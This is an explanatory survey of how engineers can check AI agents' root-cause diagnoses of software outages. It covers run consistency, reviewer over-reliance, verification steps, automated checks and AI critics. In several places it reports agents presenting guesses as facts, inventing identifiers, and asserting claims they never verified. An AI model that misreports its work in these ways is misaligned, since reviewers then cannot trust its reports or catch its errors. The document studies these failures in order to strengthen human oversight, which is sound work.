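If 24 of the 30 reports gave the same network setting as the cause, consistency would be 0.8. The single agent was more consistent than the team on both failures. It also took about 40 seconds per report, compared with the team's 130, and cost about half as much. But nobody had independently established the true causes, so we can't tell from the study whether the more consistent reports were more accurate. Nobody checked the language model's grouping either, and a different judge of similarity could have produced different scores.

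### Why runs can agree on a wrong answer

Agreement between runs is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Codex with Luna was wrong in about 31% of its runs on RCAtlas. If those mistakes were independent, all three runs would be wrong on only about 3% of incidents (0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31), but the actual figure for the two agents was 14–16%. With Sol, fewer than 1% of incidents would go unsolved in every run if mistakes were independent, but about 10% did.

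Much of this difference arises because some incidents are harder than others. Repeated runs also share the same data, instructions and model, and each can lead every run to the same mistake:

- At Westermo, neither system could read the source code of the product or the tests. If a failure came from an error in the test's own code, all 30 runs would have lacked the most direct evidence of it.
- The rule telling Gopal and Krishnan's agent to prefer the earliest anomaly pushed its start times towards the edge of the data. Running the agent again with the same rule would tend to repeat the error.
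- Palcuie saw Claude misread the same pattern in the cache graphs again and again, so a second opinion from Claude would have added little.

Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when an engineer has varied something that might have caused a shared mistake. In the invented incident, one run could start from the database's records and another from the front end's errors, or the two runs could use models from different companies. If both still identify the connection limit as the cause, the answer is less likely to come from one misleading chart or one model's bias.

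Seegers and colleagues built a version of this into their system for Volvo. Its AI analysts use different methods of investigation, and agreement between analysts counts in a hypothesis's favor. The analysts do not score their own hypotheses, because confidence figures from language models are poorly calibrated. A separate model compares the hypotheses on qualities such as how much they explain and how specific their mechanisms are.

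In eight of the nine incidents where an expert accepted a hypothesis, more than one analyst had contributed to the accepted hypothesis that ranked highest. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often several analysts agreed on a hypothesis that the experts rejected. The analysts also worked from the same summaries of the recording, so an omission there could mislead all of them. And a correct minority can lose to the majority, as happened with the truck that failed to stop at the ramp.

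### Leaving a case unresolved

*PACE-LM* (2023) was an early attempt to attach a calibrated confidence score to diagnoses of cloud incidents, using GPT-4 and records of past incidents.

JustDiag, the system from June 2026 that keeps a running list of evidence and competing explanations, takes a different approach. Bi and colleagues have it split each hypothesis into claims, and AI experts then judge whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient. It ranks the hypotheses with a simple score:

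Score = supporting judgments − contradicting judgments

In the invented incident, the connection limit might have three judgments for it and none against, for a score of 3. The payment service might have one for it and two against, for a score of −1. The scores rank the explanations, but a score of 3 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right, and Bi and colleagues do not present it as a probability. A hypothesis with more claims can also score higher simply because it collects more judgments.

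JustDiag can end a case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. A stalled case still includes a leading hypothesis, the alternatives, the conflicts between them, and a suggested next check. In one incident, a server had a surge of connections, a heavy load and slow storage. A version of the system without the added record-keeping closed the case and identified the disk as the cause. JustDiag's leading hypothesis was that connections had overwhelmed an application, but it kept two other explanations open and left the case stalled. An engineer reading this report would know that the disk was not yet established as the cause.

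Bi and colleagues compared the two versions on 66 real incidents from a large data center. A GPT-5.4 judge scored the answers against accounts written by engineers.

| Measure | JustDiag | Without the added record-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Quality of the process | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Cases completed | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |

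The answers improved somewhat but took about 45% more time. The system can leave cases open, which Bi and colleagues describe as "calibrated", but they did not measure calibration. JustDiag stalled on only three cases and marked 61 as resolved, which seems a lot given that its answers had an average quality score of 57.7. Because that score is not a success rate, it does not show how many of the 61 diagnoses were wrong.

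The comparison also does not show whether JustDiag left the right cases open. To find out, engineers could establish the true cause of every test incident, including the stalled ones, and compare how often the leading hypothesis was right in stalled and resolved cases. If the rates were similar, JustDiag would be about as likely to stall on a correct diagnosis as on a wrong one.

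## How human reviewers respond to a written diagnosis

An engineer usually reads an agent's diagnosis before anyone acts on it. This review catches mistakes only if the engineer can tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one. A written explanation might make that easier, or it might make the engineer more likely to agree with the diagnosis even when it is wrong.

These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent produces 100 diagnoses, 80 of them correct. One group of engineers sees only the answers, and another also sees the explanations.

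| | Right diagnoses accepted (of 80) | Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 20) | Correct judgments (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| With explanations | 64 | 12 | 72 |

The second group makes more correct judgments but is no better at distinguishing right diagnoses from wrong ones. Its members are 20 percentage points more likely to accept any diagnosis, which raises their score because most of the diagnoses are right, but they also accept four more of the wrong ones. A study therefore has to report its results on wrong answers separately to show whether explanations inform reviewers or only persuade them.

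### Two experiments with programmers

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave graduate students a tool that ranked lines of code by how suspicious they looked, based on which lines ran in failing and passing tests, without giving reasons. In the main experiment, 24 students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs, one in a Tetris game and one in a program that reads XML, a format for storing data. Each student used the tool on one bug and an ordinary debugger on the other.

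| Average time to finish | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all students | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, the ten students who solved both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| XML program | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. It is weak evidence that the tool helps skilled programmers, because Parnin and Orso chose those ten students based on how well they had done.

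Ten students clicked on the faulty line in the tool's list, but only one of them then stopped using the tool. The others kept inspecting lines for another ten minutes on average, so most of their time with the tool came after they had seen the fault. The location alone was apparently not enough for them to recognize it, and many students asked for an explanation of why each line was on the list. The tool may still have steered students towards the fault. Several students without the tool stopped the Tetris blocks from misbehaving by working around the fault, and nobody with the tool did so.

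Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, tested whether explanations help people judge patches. Their system, AutoSD, asks a language model for a hypothesis about a bug, runs a debugger to test it, and eventually writes a patch. The record of hypotheses and test results serves as the explanation. Twenty people, including six professional developers, each judged four correct patches and two wrong ones. They saw the explanation for three of these, chosen at random.

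The explanations did not significantly change how long people took. Accuracy rose on seven of the 12 patches in the study and fell on two. It rose on both of the wrong patches for real bugs, which is the best sign that the explanations did more than persuade people to accept patches. On one of the two patches where accuracy fell, the explanation made people more cautious, and they answered that they needed more information. On the other, those who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny.

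About ten people judged each patch, and only about half of them saw the explanation, so one person's answer could change a result by roughly 20 percentage points. The participants also had the code and a failing test. Omissions are harder to notice in a diagnosis of an outage, because the engineer reading it has to trust the agent's selection from millions of rows of telemetry.

### Liking an explanation and judging it correctly

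People's opinions of the AutoSD explanations poorly predicted whether the explanations helped them. Only 16% of readers liked the explanation for one of the wrong patches, yet readers who saw it judged the patch more accurately. More than half of the students were satisfied with the system, compared with one of the six professionals. The professionals found the explanations wordy and complained that the explanations weren't connected to what the software was supposed to do. They said that without that connection, they would have to verify each explanation rigorously and would gain little from it.

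Many evaluations measure only readers' opinions. In *Better Debugging*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that users' satisfaction scores were 67% higher for explanations written by a language model than for explanations from a conventional code analyzer. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), developers read explanations of failures in automated builds and tests, and 80.8% of their ratings expressed confidence in the diagnosis. Neither figure measures how often those readers would have rejected a wrong explanation. A company that chooses an agent by asking engineers which reports they prefer may end up with the most persuasive agent rather than the most accurate one. Using a model as the judge does not avoid this problem, because models can be more lenient than people about gaps in reasoning.

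### Engineers reading reports about their own systems

At Westermo, a network equipment maker, Jansson and colleagues asked six practitioners, including developers, a release manager and a project manager, to rate four reports on two real test failures. They disagreed widely, with ratings for correctness, usefulness and trust ranging from the lowest possible mark to the highest. The true causes of the failures were unknown, so there was no way to tell who was right.

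In a discussion afterwards, the participants said the evidence was one of the most valuable parts of the report, because it led them to relevant log entries even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the stated confidence hard to interpret. They also warned that a wrong statement can keep influencing an investigation after the engineer has put the report aside. For example, an engineer may never think to check a component that the report described as normal.

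In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) come closer to testing whether readers notice mistakes. They injected ten faults into a company's test system, and their agent named the right cause every time. Two raters scored each report on its correctness, evidence and proposed fixes, and an on-call engineer then reviewed the scores. The raters agreed on 25 of the 30 scores, but the engineer lowered four of those 25 from full marks. One report recommended checking the connection to a password store that appeared nowhere in its evidence. Another gave a command for searching the wrong company's software registry. Both raters missed these problems, even though neither was dealing with an outage at the time.

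Senja and colleagues also showed some of the reports to six on-call engineers. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but doubted the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". The agent had named the right cause in every report they saw, so the interviews cannot show whether the engineers would have noticed a wrong one.

One interviewee described a real incident in which fully trusting the agent would have been a mistake. The agent correctly reported that a program could not start because the system could not download its image (the packaged copy of the software). It missed the underlying cause, a cleanup rule that had deleted the image. The agent had no access to the records of that rule, and its report gave no sign that they were missing.

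### What on-call teams leave to people

Teams that already use agents on call generally let them investigate freely but leave most decisions to engineers. The two most detailed accounts come from employees describing their own companies' products, so they are better evidence of what teams do than of how well it works.

The agent on Amazon's Kiro team has read-only access to the cloud accounts it investigates. Somarouthu reports that every claim it posts links to the query behind it. For ambiguous cases, models from three companies assess the evidence in parallel, and the agent gathers more if their results differ. In the Sunday-morning incident, the engineer on call read the finished report and chose the next step in a one-sentence reply. Engineers also review the playbooks the agent drafts after unfamiliar incidents.

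Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company handles failures in the systems that build and test its software. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and engineers can redirect the investigation or suggest a hypothesis in the same chat. Most fixes arrive as proposed code changes, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. The team allows more autonomy when releasing new features, where a separate agent gradually turns them on for more users and can reduce the rollout if it detects problems.

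A human decision offers less protection when all the information behind it comes from the agent. In one of Anthropic's examples, about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, and reported that the flag could safely be switched back. The engineer asked a colleague to switch it back, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the system had recovered.

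An approval also doesn't show whether the engineer checked anything first. A company whose reports link to their evidence could record how often engineers open those links before deciding. If they rarely do, the review is probably catching few mistakes.

### Over-reliance, anchoring and loss of skill

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's answer without the scrutiny it needs. The AutoSD study includes a clear example involving one patch, but none of the studies here measured how often on-call engineers accept a wrong diagnosis. The evidence that they might often do so comes from other groups of people.

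*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who at first did little or no checking of AI answers and faced no consequences. Asked about verification in a focus group, one student described consulting a second AI model, which gave similar answers to the first and was little help.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested a system that helps researchers write literature reviews and requires a person to approve each stage. After using it briefly, 22 of 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. This suggests that some people will treat a required approval as a formality, although the study measured what participants said they would do, and a literature review is less urgent than an outage.

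Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first explanation they encounter. The participants at Westermo described this risk, and one of the engineers who read the *ARGUS* reports feared that an early diagnosis labeled high confidence would send the whole team in the wrong direction. Palcuie's experience at Anthropic, where newcomers readily accept Claude's wrong explanation of the cache failures, fits the same pattern. These are all practitioners' observations or expectations. Measuring anchoring would require giving some engineers a wrong diagnosis at the start and others none, then comparing where they looked.

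That comparison is becoming hard to make in normal work. At Anthropic, Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, so engineers there will often read its hypothesis before they have formed their own.

Loss of skill is the least well supported of the three concerns, because nobody in these studies measured it. Palcuie explains how it could happen. Experienced responders are good at diagnosis largely because they have lived through earlier outages. If an agent finds the error and suggests undoing a release, an engineer who merely approves may learn little. Junior engineers would also lose the easy incidents they now practice on, and might be unprepared for the first serious one that the agent cannot solve. A company could check for loss of skill by having engineers diagnose a few old incidents without the agent each year and comparing the results over time.

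### Does a readable report save a competent engineer time?

The argument for written diagnoses is that a good engineer can follow a clear trail of evidence much faster than they could assemble one. The Westermo participants suggested that even a wrong report could save time if it gathers the right logs. Palcuie describes a teammate who had been on the team for two or three months and was not yet trained for on-call work. The teammate pointed Claude at the logs, and Claude found the crashing line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

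The engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* estimated that its reports saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar failures but only two to five minutes on routine ones. They based these estimates on finished reports, and nobody timed an investigation. *Diviner* (2026) reports that engineers using an agent on large-scale infrastructure spent about 15% less effort before containing an incident, and that another measure of incident outcomes was about 52% lower. The agent identified the exact cause in 45% of cases and gave a useful direction in 60%, so a diagnosis seems able to help without being fully right. However, special alerts started the agent about half an hour before responders would normally have been called, which may account for some of the improvement.

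The reports save time overall only if the useful ones save more time than the wrong ones waste. Suppose 60% of an agent's reports point in a useful direction, and each of those saves 25 minutes on an unfamiliar failure.

Break-even cost of a misleading report = 25 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 37.5 minutes

The agent saves time on average if a misleading report wastes less time than that. For a routine failure with a saving of 3.5 minutes, the limit is only about five minutes, and an engineer could easily spend that long following one bad lead. An engineer who knows the system well would recognize many bad leads sooner, but also has less to gain from a good one.

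Reports therefore seem to save the most time for people working outside their expertise, who are also the least able to notice that a report is wrong. For experienced engineers with familiar failures, the benefit looks small. The controlled experiments offer little support for a large gain in speed. AutoSD's explanations improved accuracy without saving time, and the tool that Parnin and Orso tested produced no clear benefit on the harder bug. Both experiments are old, and neither measured the time needed to search a large system's telemetry, where current agents have the greatest advantage.

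### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to tell engineers that they are responsible. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), eight on-call engineers received a short training in how to read an agent's output and were told that they remained the decision-makers. They also had to review the agent's changes to the team's written procedures, which had lower priority than live incidents. Such training takes little effort, but engineers who know they are responsible may still lack the time to check.

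A required approval takes more time, and Islam and colleagues' results suggest that it will not make everyone check. They cite work by Buçinca and others, which found less over-reliance on AI recommendations with "cognitive forcing", or designing a system so that people have to think about a problem before they can accept an answer. During an incident, engineers could write down a hypothesis, and one observation that would disprove it, before opening the agent's report. Some students in the AutoSD study chose to work roughly this way, thinking through the patch before comparing their view with the explanation. Kang and colleagues did not report whether those students were more accurate.

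Writing a hypothesis before reading the report should barely delay an engineer who is already at work, because the agent needs several minutes to finish anyway. At night, it would remove one of the main benefits of the reports. One engineer interviewed for *ARGUS* liked being able to read a report and decide whether to escalate an alert without opening a laptop. A team might reasonably require a written hypothesis only when someone is about to change a production system or when the incident is serious enough to involve several people.

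Anthropic uses a different safeguard for its post-incident reports. Claude drafts each report and inserts a to-do item for a person wherever it is unsure, and the report becomes official only after people have resolved every item. Palcuie introduced this after seeing readable but unchecked drafts spread through a company and distort its record of what had happened. The method gives reviewers a definite task, but it depends on Claude marking its uncertain claims, and models often state guesses as facts. Reviewers therefore also need to check some of the unmarked sentences.

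A report's layout is easy to change, but a more convenient layout may not help readers catch errors. Four of the six *ARGUS* interviewees found the reports too dense to read during an outage. The Westermo participants suggested initially hiding the sections on assumptions and limitations, and *ARGUS* already hides its list of failed queries until the reader opens it. These sections are the most likely to show what the agent never examined. A short report could still state the most important gap in its opening lines, for example "The connection limit fell at 14:02. I could not read the database's own log."

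Several *ARGUS* interviewees proposed that gaps in the evidence could lower a report's confidence label, but that nothing could raise it above what the evidence supports. Senja and colleagues recommend that agents propose commands only when a team has separately authorized it. This would remove the part of the report that engineers trusted least, but leave them more to work out themselves during an outage.

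## Checking a diagnosis step by step

An engineer can often check a diagnosis that they could not have produced. In the invented incident, an engineer would have to notice one changed setting among millions of rows of telemetry to find the cause, but could check a proposed cause just by looking up that setting, a few charts and some timestamps.

Suppose the engineer on call has never worked on the inventory database. At 14:20 an agent posts this report:

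> The 14:02 release cut the inventory database's connection limit from 100 to 10. Inventory's requests queued for a connection and timed out. Cart then failed because it could not get stock counts, and the front end began returning errors at 14:05.

A colleague suspects the payment service instead, because its retries make the tallest spike. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The engineer can stop when the diagnosis fails a check or is reliable enough for the decision that depends on it.

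### Split the report into claims

The engineer first writes each claim as a separate sentence and notes what evidence the agent gave for it. Suppose the agent linked one query as evidence for the change in the limit and another for the queue, but gave nothing to show that cart failed for lack of stock counts. The engineer can then see that the claim about cart has no support. If the next decision is whether to undo the release, the claim about the release is the one to check first.

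Splitting the report exposes unsupported claims that are easy to miss in a fluent paragraph. It does not show whether the supported claims are true, and it can't reveal a second cause the agent never mentioned.

Bi and colleagues tested a similar step in their system JustDiag, which judges each hypothesis claim by claim. Without the step, the average quality score of its answers on ten incidents fell from 53.6 to 45.9. Part of the drop may have come from having fewer hypotheses, since removing the step also left the system with one instead of about three. In a separate test, three claims per hypothesis gave better answers than two (60.8 against 52.0), while four took over 60% longer than three with no improvement. Ten incidents are too few for firm conclusions.

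### Rerun the queries

Next, the engineer reruns each query the agent cited and searches for every component and log line that the report mentions. In the example, the settings history should show the limit dropping from 100 to 10 at 14:02, and the chart of waiting requests should come from the live database, not from a test copy with a similar name.

This catches invented components, misquoted numbers, and data from the wrong place or hour, but not misreadings of real data. The colleague's theory would pass, because payment's retries did spike.

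Rerunning a query can also repeat the agent's mistake. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud failures, describes how an agent can test a connection on the wrong port (the numbered channel on which a program listens) and mistake the resulting failure for a symptom of the incident. An engineer who runs the same command will see the same failure. Running the command on a similar component known to be healthy helps, because if it fails there too, the problem is probably in the test.

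### Compare times, healthy periods and peers

Three quick comparisons can rule out many wrong causes.

**Timing.** A cause must come before its effects. The agent's diagnosis passes this check because the limit fell at 14:02 and the errors began at 14:05. Payment's retries began only after cart had stopped responding, so the colleague's theory fails. The engineer should date the start of the failure from the earliest sign of trouble instead of the alarm, because alarms often go off late.

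The engineer looks at the same hour on the previous day, when the site was working. If the limit was already 10 then, it can't explain the outage by itself.

The engineer looks for **peers**, similar components that did not fail. Suppose the same release also cut the order database's connection limit to 10, and that database kept working. This counts against the diagnosis only if the order database also normally needs more than 10 connections. The comparison also matters when a report attributes the failure to one copy of a service. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* lists 16 reasoning failures, including blaming a single copy without evidence that sets it apart from the others.

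*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a telecom system in which six components looked abnormal between 04:00 and 04:30. Two databases had brief spikes in connections between about 04:01 and 04:03, two pods were slow, and two machines had busy processors. The overall measure of service health did not drop until 04:19, so the database spikes were unlikely causes. One pod's processor use rose at 04:19 and stayed high, while a neighboring pod on the same machine was unaffected. A fault in the machine would have affected both pods, so the fault was more likely to be in the first pod, which was the true cause.

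Wang and colleagues also measured what these comparisons contributed. On 51 telecom cases, removing the part of their system that compares neighboring pods cut the share of fully correct answers by 37.3 percentage points. Removing the overall health signal cut it by 3.9 points, or two cases. In tests on the other two systems, neither removal had much effect. Some of the larger drop comes from losing a second function, because the same part also lets their system trace slow pods back to a faulty machine.

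A change can pass these comparisons by coincidence. If the 14:02 release also changed how long cart waits for a response, that change would pass the timing check too. A strict timing check can also reject a true cause, such as a slow leak that began days before anyone noticed a symptom.

### Test each link in the path

The engineer now examines the calls between each pair of components in the path, starting from the database:

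- **Database to inventory.** All ten connections are in use, and inventory's requests are waiting for one.
- **Inventory to cart.** Cart's requests for stock counts time out before cart starts returning errors.
- **Cart to front end.** The front end's errors come from calls to cart.

For each link, the engineer can also look for requests that avoid it. Emptying a shopping cart doesn't require a stock count, so if the path is right, requests to empty a cart should still succeed.

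*Cloud-OpsBench* includes an agent that gave the correct diagnosis without checking its central claim. The agent reported that the labels a service uses to find its running copies didn't match the labels on those copies, but it never retrieved the copies' labels. The report on the inventory database could have the same flaw. A limit of 10 connections is a problem only if inventory needs more than that, and the agent may have looked up the limit without checking how many inventory needs. A chart showing 60 connections in use at the same hour the day before would supply the missing evidence.

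Testing each link reveals skipped steps, confusion between caller and callee, and healthy services that the agent added to the path, but it doesn't reveal whether the path starts too late. Every link could be correct in a path that starts at the inventory service, even if an earlier fault caused the problem there. The engineer should therefore also ask what made the first component in the path change.

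### Ask what a rival explanation predicts

Some evidence fits several explanations. A slow disk would also make requests queue for a connection, because each query would hold its connection for longer. The queue therefore can't show whether the limit or the disk is the cause, and the engineer needs an observation that would differ between the two.

| Rival explanation | What the rival predicts | What the connection limit predicts |
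|---|---|---|
| The database's disk is slow | Queries run slowly even after they get a connection | Queries run at normal speed once connected |
| A surge of shoppers | Far more visits than the day before | About as many visits as the day before |
| Payment's retries overloaded cart | Retries rise before cart's first error | Retries rise after cart's first error |

An engineer who doesn't know databases can ask a colleague or another agent to suggest rival explanations and predictions. Writing the predictions down before looking at the data helps, because almost any result can seem to fit a favored theory afterwards. AutoSD, built by Kang and colleagues, has to predict the result of each experiment before running it.

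This step catches diagnoses that an agent settled on too early. It can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

### Change something and see what happens

So far the engineer has only observed the system. Under the counterfactual definition of a cause, the best evidence comes from changing the suspected cause.

To **reproduce the failure**, the engineer sets the connection limit to 10 on a test copy of the site and sends it realistic traffic. If the diagnosis is right, the same errors should appear in the same order. If the test traffic needs only eight connections, nothing will fail, but the limit could still be the cause of the original failure.

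One success or failure can be due to chance, so the test needs a control. In the earlier example of restarting an AI agent's failed run, *ReplayRCA* (2026) continues the run five times with the new action and five times with the original, then subtracts the original action's success rate from the new action's. A team testing the shopping site can likewise run it several times at each limit.

The engineer **reverts the change** by setting the live limit back to 100, then watches the queue, the cart and the front end. If the diagnosis is right, they should recover in that order. Changing only the limit gives the clearest result, because undoing the whole release would also reverse its other changes. During an outage, though, undoing the whole release may be quicker and safer, and the team can work out later which part caused the failure.

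**Restoring the fault** tests whether the errors return when the limit goes back to 10. If they do, a coincidence is much less likely, because it would have to happen twice. This test belongs on the test copy, because running it on the live site would harm customers.

When the bug is in code, all three steps take little effort, and a program can do them. AutoSD, for example, can replace an expression, add or delete a line, and rerun the failing test.

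Changing the suspected cause to see whether the failure stops exposes coincidences and effects mistaken for causes. The report can still be wrong about the mechanism, since raising a limit could end an outage even if the report misstated how the queue formed. The test also doesn't reveal other conditions the failure needed, such as a missing check before the release.

### Why a successful fix may not prove the cause

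*OpsAgent* (2025), a multi-agent system for handling incidents, treats a successful fix as confirmation of the diagnosis and closes the incident. If the fix fails, it sensibly investigates again. Closing the incident after a successful fix is risky, because agents with a wrong diagnosis often fix the problem anyway, as the SREGym results showed.

A restart can make a wrong diagnosis look right. Suppose the release never touched the connection limit, and a bug makes the inventory service keep some connections after it has finished with them. Over three days the service leaks all 100 connections, and requests begin to time out. An agent blames a temporary overload and restarts the service. The restart releases every connection and the errors stop, as they would if the overload theory were correct. But the bug is still there, so the site fails again three days later.

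The restart proved little because it would have worked under either explanation. A better test is to watch the number of open connections afterwards. It should stay roughly level if the cause was a temporary overload and climb steadily if there is a leak. The engineer also has to watch for long enough, because a fault that took three days to build up can't be ruled out after an hour.

A fall in traffic could also explain a recovery. When a change affects many servers, a team can revert it on half of them first. If only those servers recover, falling traffic is not the explanation.

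A failed fix doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong either. After the engineer restores the limit, payment's backlog of retries might keep cart overloaded and the site down for several minutes.

### When nobody can intervene

Sometimes a diagnosis is hard to test because the fault has already gone, the system belongs to another company, or the only available test would destroy data. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers analyze agents' runs, lists irreversible actions, outside dependencies and cost as similar obstacles.

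The engineer can then look for cases where the suspected cause varied on its own. If one region's database missed the release and stayed healthy, comparing it with the others resembles an experiment, provided that region was about as busy. The diagnosis would also gain support if the errors stopped overnight, when demand fell and inventory needed fewer than ten connections, and returned in the morning, even though nobody had changed the limit.

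If no such comparison exists, the team can choose an action that helps under several explanations and is easy to undo, such as showing customers yesterday's stock counts. It can also start recording the missing evidence so that it can settle the question the next time the failure occurs. The incident record should then call the cause probable and name the test that nobody could run. Otherwise a later reader, or an agent that learns from old incidents, may treat the diagnosis as established.

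### How much each check adds

A check is useful if correct diagnoses usually pass it and wrong ones usually fail. The following figures are invented to show the calculation. Suppose 75% of an agent's diagnoses are right. Correct diagnoses pass a timing check 95% of the time and wrong ones 50%, since many harmless events also happen just before an outage. Correct diagnoses pass a revert test 90% of the time and wrong ones 15%.

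With 4,000 diagnoses, the numbers work out as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |
| Passed the timing check | 2,850 | 500 | 85% |
| Passed the revert test too | 2,565 | 75 | 97% |

Passing the timing check raises the chance that a diagnosis is right by only ten percentage points, because half of the wrong diagnoses also pass. Failing it changes the chance much more, from 75% to 23%, since only 150 of the 650 diagnoses that fail are right. A diagnosis that passes the timing check but fails the revert test has a 40% chance of being right, which is too high to discard it without further checking.

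The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong diagnosis that passes the timing check is no more likely than other wrong ones to pass the revert test. That may not be true. For example, if the 14:02 release contained two changes and the agent blamed the harmless one, the diagnosis would pass the timing check. It would also pass the revert test if the engineer undid the whole release. If half of the 500 remaining wrong diagnoses passed the revert test for this reason, instead of 15%, the final figure would be 91% rather than 97%.

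### Checks that a program can run

Programs can do some of this work before an engineer sees the report. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* recommends automatic checks on whether the evidence is sufficient, whether events are in a possible order, and whether the claimed path fits a map of the system.

The simplest automatic check looks for identifiers that the model mentions but no tool returned. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* applied it to 360 runs, in which four models diagnosed nine invented incidents. Three of the models made up no identifiers, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-120B, made up 2.11% of those it mentioned.

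Passing this check is only weak evidence that a diagnosis is accurate. Llama 3.3 70B invented nothing, yet it got the cause, its type and the supporting evidence all correct in only 68% of its completed runs, and in only 10% when the evidence was spread over several components. The check needs almost no resources, so it makes sense to run it on every report, but only to reject bad ones.

DiagGuard, the set of added checks that Lu and colleagues tested, runs during the investigation. It has two parts, and neither has access to the correct answer. The Grounder gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, so that the agent is less likely to overlook a whole kind of evidence. The Verifier gives the agent a list of common mistakes before it starts, and later makes it compare its draft answer with the evidence it has collected.

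Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. mABC gained the most, 35.1 percentage points, but it had been right only 3.5% of the time. ThinkDepth.ai, a much stronger agent, gained between 3.5 and 9.0 points. Gains for a company that already has a good agent should be closer to ThinkDepth.ai's.

Lu and colleagues also tested each part separately, running ThinkDepth.ai five times on each of 400 incidents.

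| Version | Accuracy | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| Both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

The Grounder alone produced half of the total gain for about one extra cent per incident, so it is the better part to try first. Neither part removes the need to test links by hand. The share of runs with a claimed but untested link fell only from 57.3% to 44.7% on the benchmark where Lu and colleagues counted errors.

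### A second agent as critic

A second agent can also review the diagnosis, though how well this works depends partly on how it conducts the review. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined AI critics on puzzles and programming problems. The critics had worked through the problem themselves in 95–100% of the reviews where they judged an answer correctly, and had accepted the original model's framing of the problem in 85–100% of the reviews where they wrongly approved one. A critic of the inventory report should therefore get the alert and the telemetry first, and see the report only after reaching its own conclusion.

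The critic also needs specific instructions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models that checked flawed chains of reasoning found 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Replacing a general prompt with one that listed the types of error raised the share of omissions they caught from 31% to 79%, without more false alarms. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound chains. Omissions matter a great deal in diagnosis because the usual problem is a comparison the agent never made, so the critic's instructions should list the checks above one by one.

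A critic that runs on the same model as the original agent may make the same mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews against the model's raw output, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

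Researchers disagree about how much models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models from different families both misjudged 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found only 16–21% overlap in the errors three leading models made when checking other agents' work against a list of requirements.

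The evidence closest to root-cause analysis suggests that models from different companies fail on many of the same incidents. Wang and colleagues ran their system with models from two companies, and both models failed on 81–87% of the incidents that at least one of them failed on. They did not report whether the models gave the same wrong answers. Both models worked from the same extracted evidence, so ambiguous or missing evidence could have misled both. A critic from another company is therefore likely to be more useful if it can query the raw telemetry itself.

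If the overlap is large, a critic's approval adds little. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a critic approves 95% of correct diagnoses and 80% of wrong ones. Its approval would raise the chance that a diagnosis is right from 75% to only 78%. A specific objection is more useful, because the engineer can check it.

### Match the checking to the harm

How far to go depends on what a wrong diagnosis would cost. The earlier threshold for acting on an agent's stated confidence is one case of a general rule:

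Break-even chance = harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

Suppose that raising the connection limit would save 60 minutes of outage if the diagnosis is right and waste 5 minutes if it is wrong. The break-even chance is 5 ÷ 65, or about 8%, so even a weak diagnosis justifies trying it, provided the database can safely handle 100 connections. Suppose instead that the agent recommends switching to a backup database that lacks the last hour of orders, and that the harm from a wrong switch would be 20 times the benefit of a right one. The break-even chance is then 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. In the worked example, a diagnosis that has passed only the timing check has an 85% chance of being right, which is too low to justify the switch.

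| Decision | Harm if the diagnosis is wrong | Checks to finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the inventory team | A few minutes of their time | Separate the claims and confirm that the named components exist |
| Raise the limit to 100 | A few more minutes of outage | Confirm the change, its timing and the queue |
| Close the incident | The same outage later | Test every link and the main rivals, then watch long enough after the fix |
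| Switch to the backup database | Lost orders | All of the above that are possible, plus a test on a copy and a second engineer's review |

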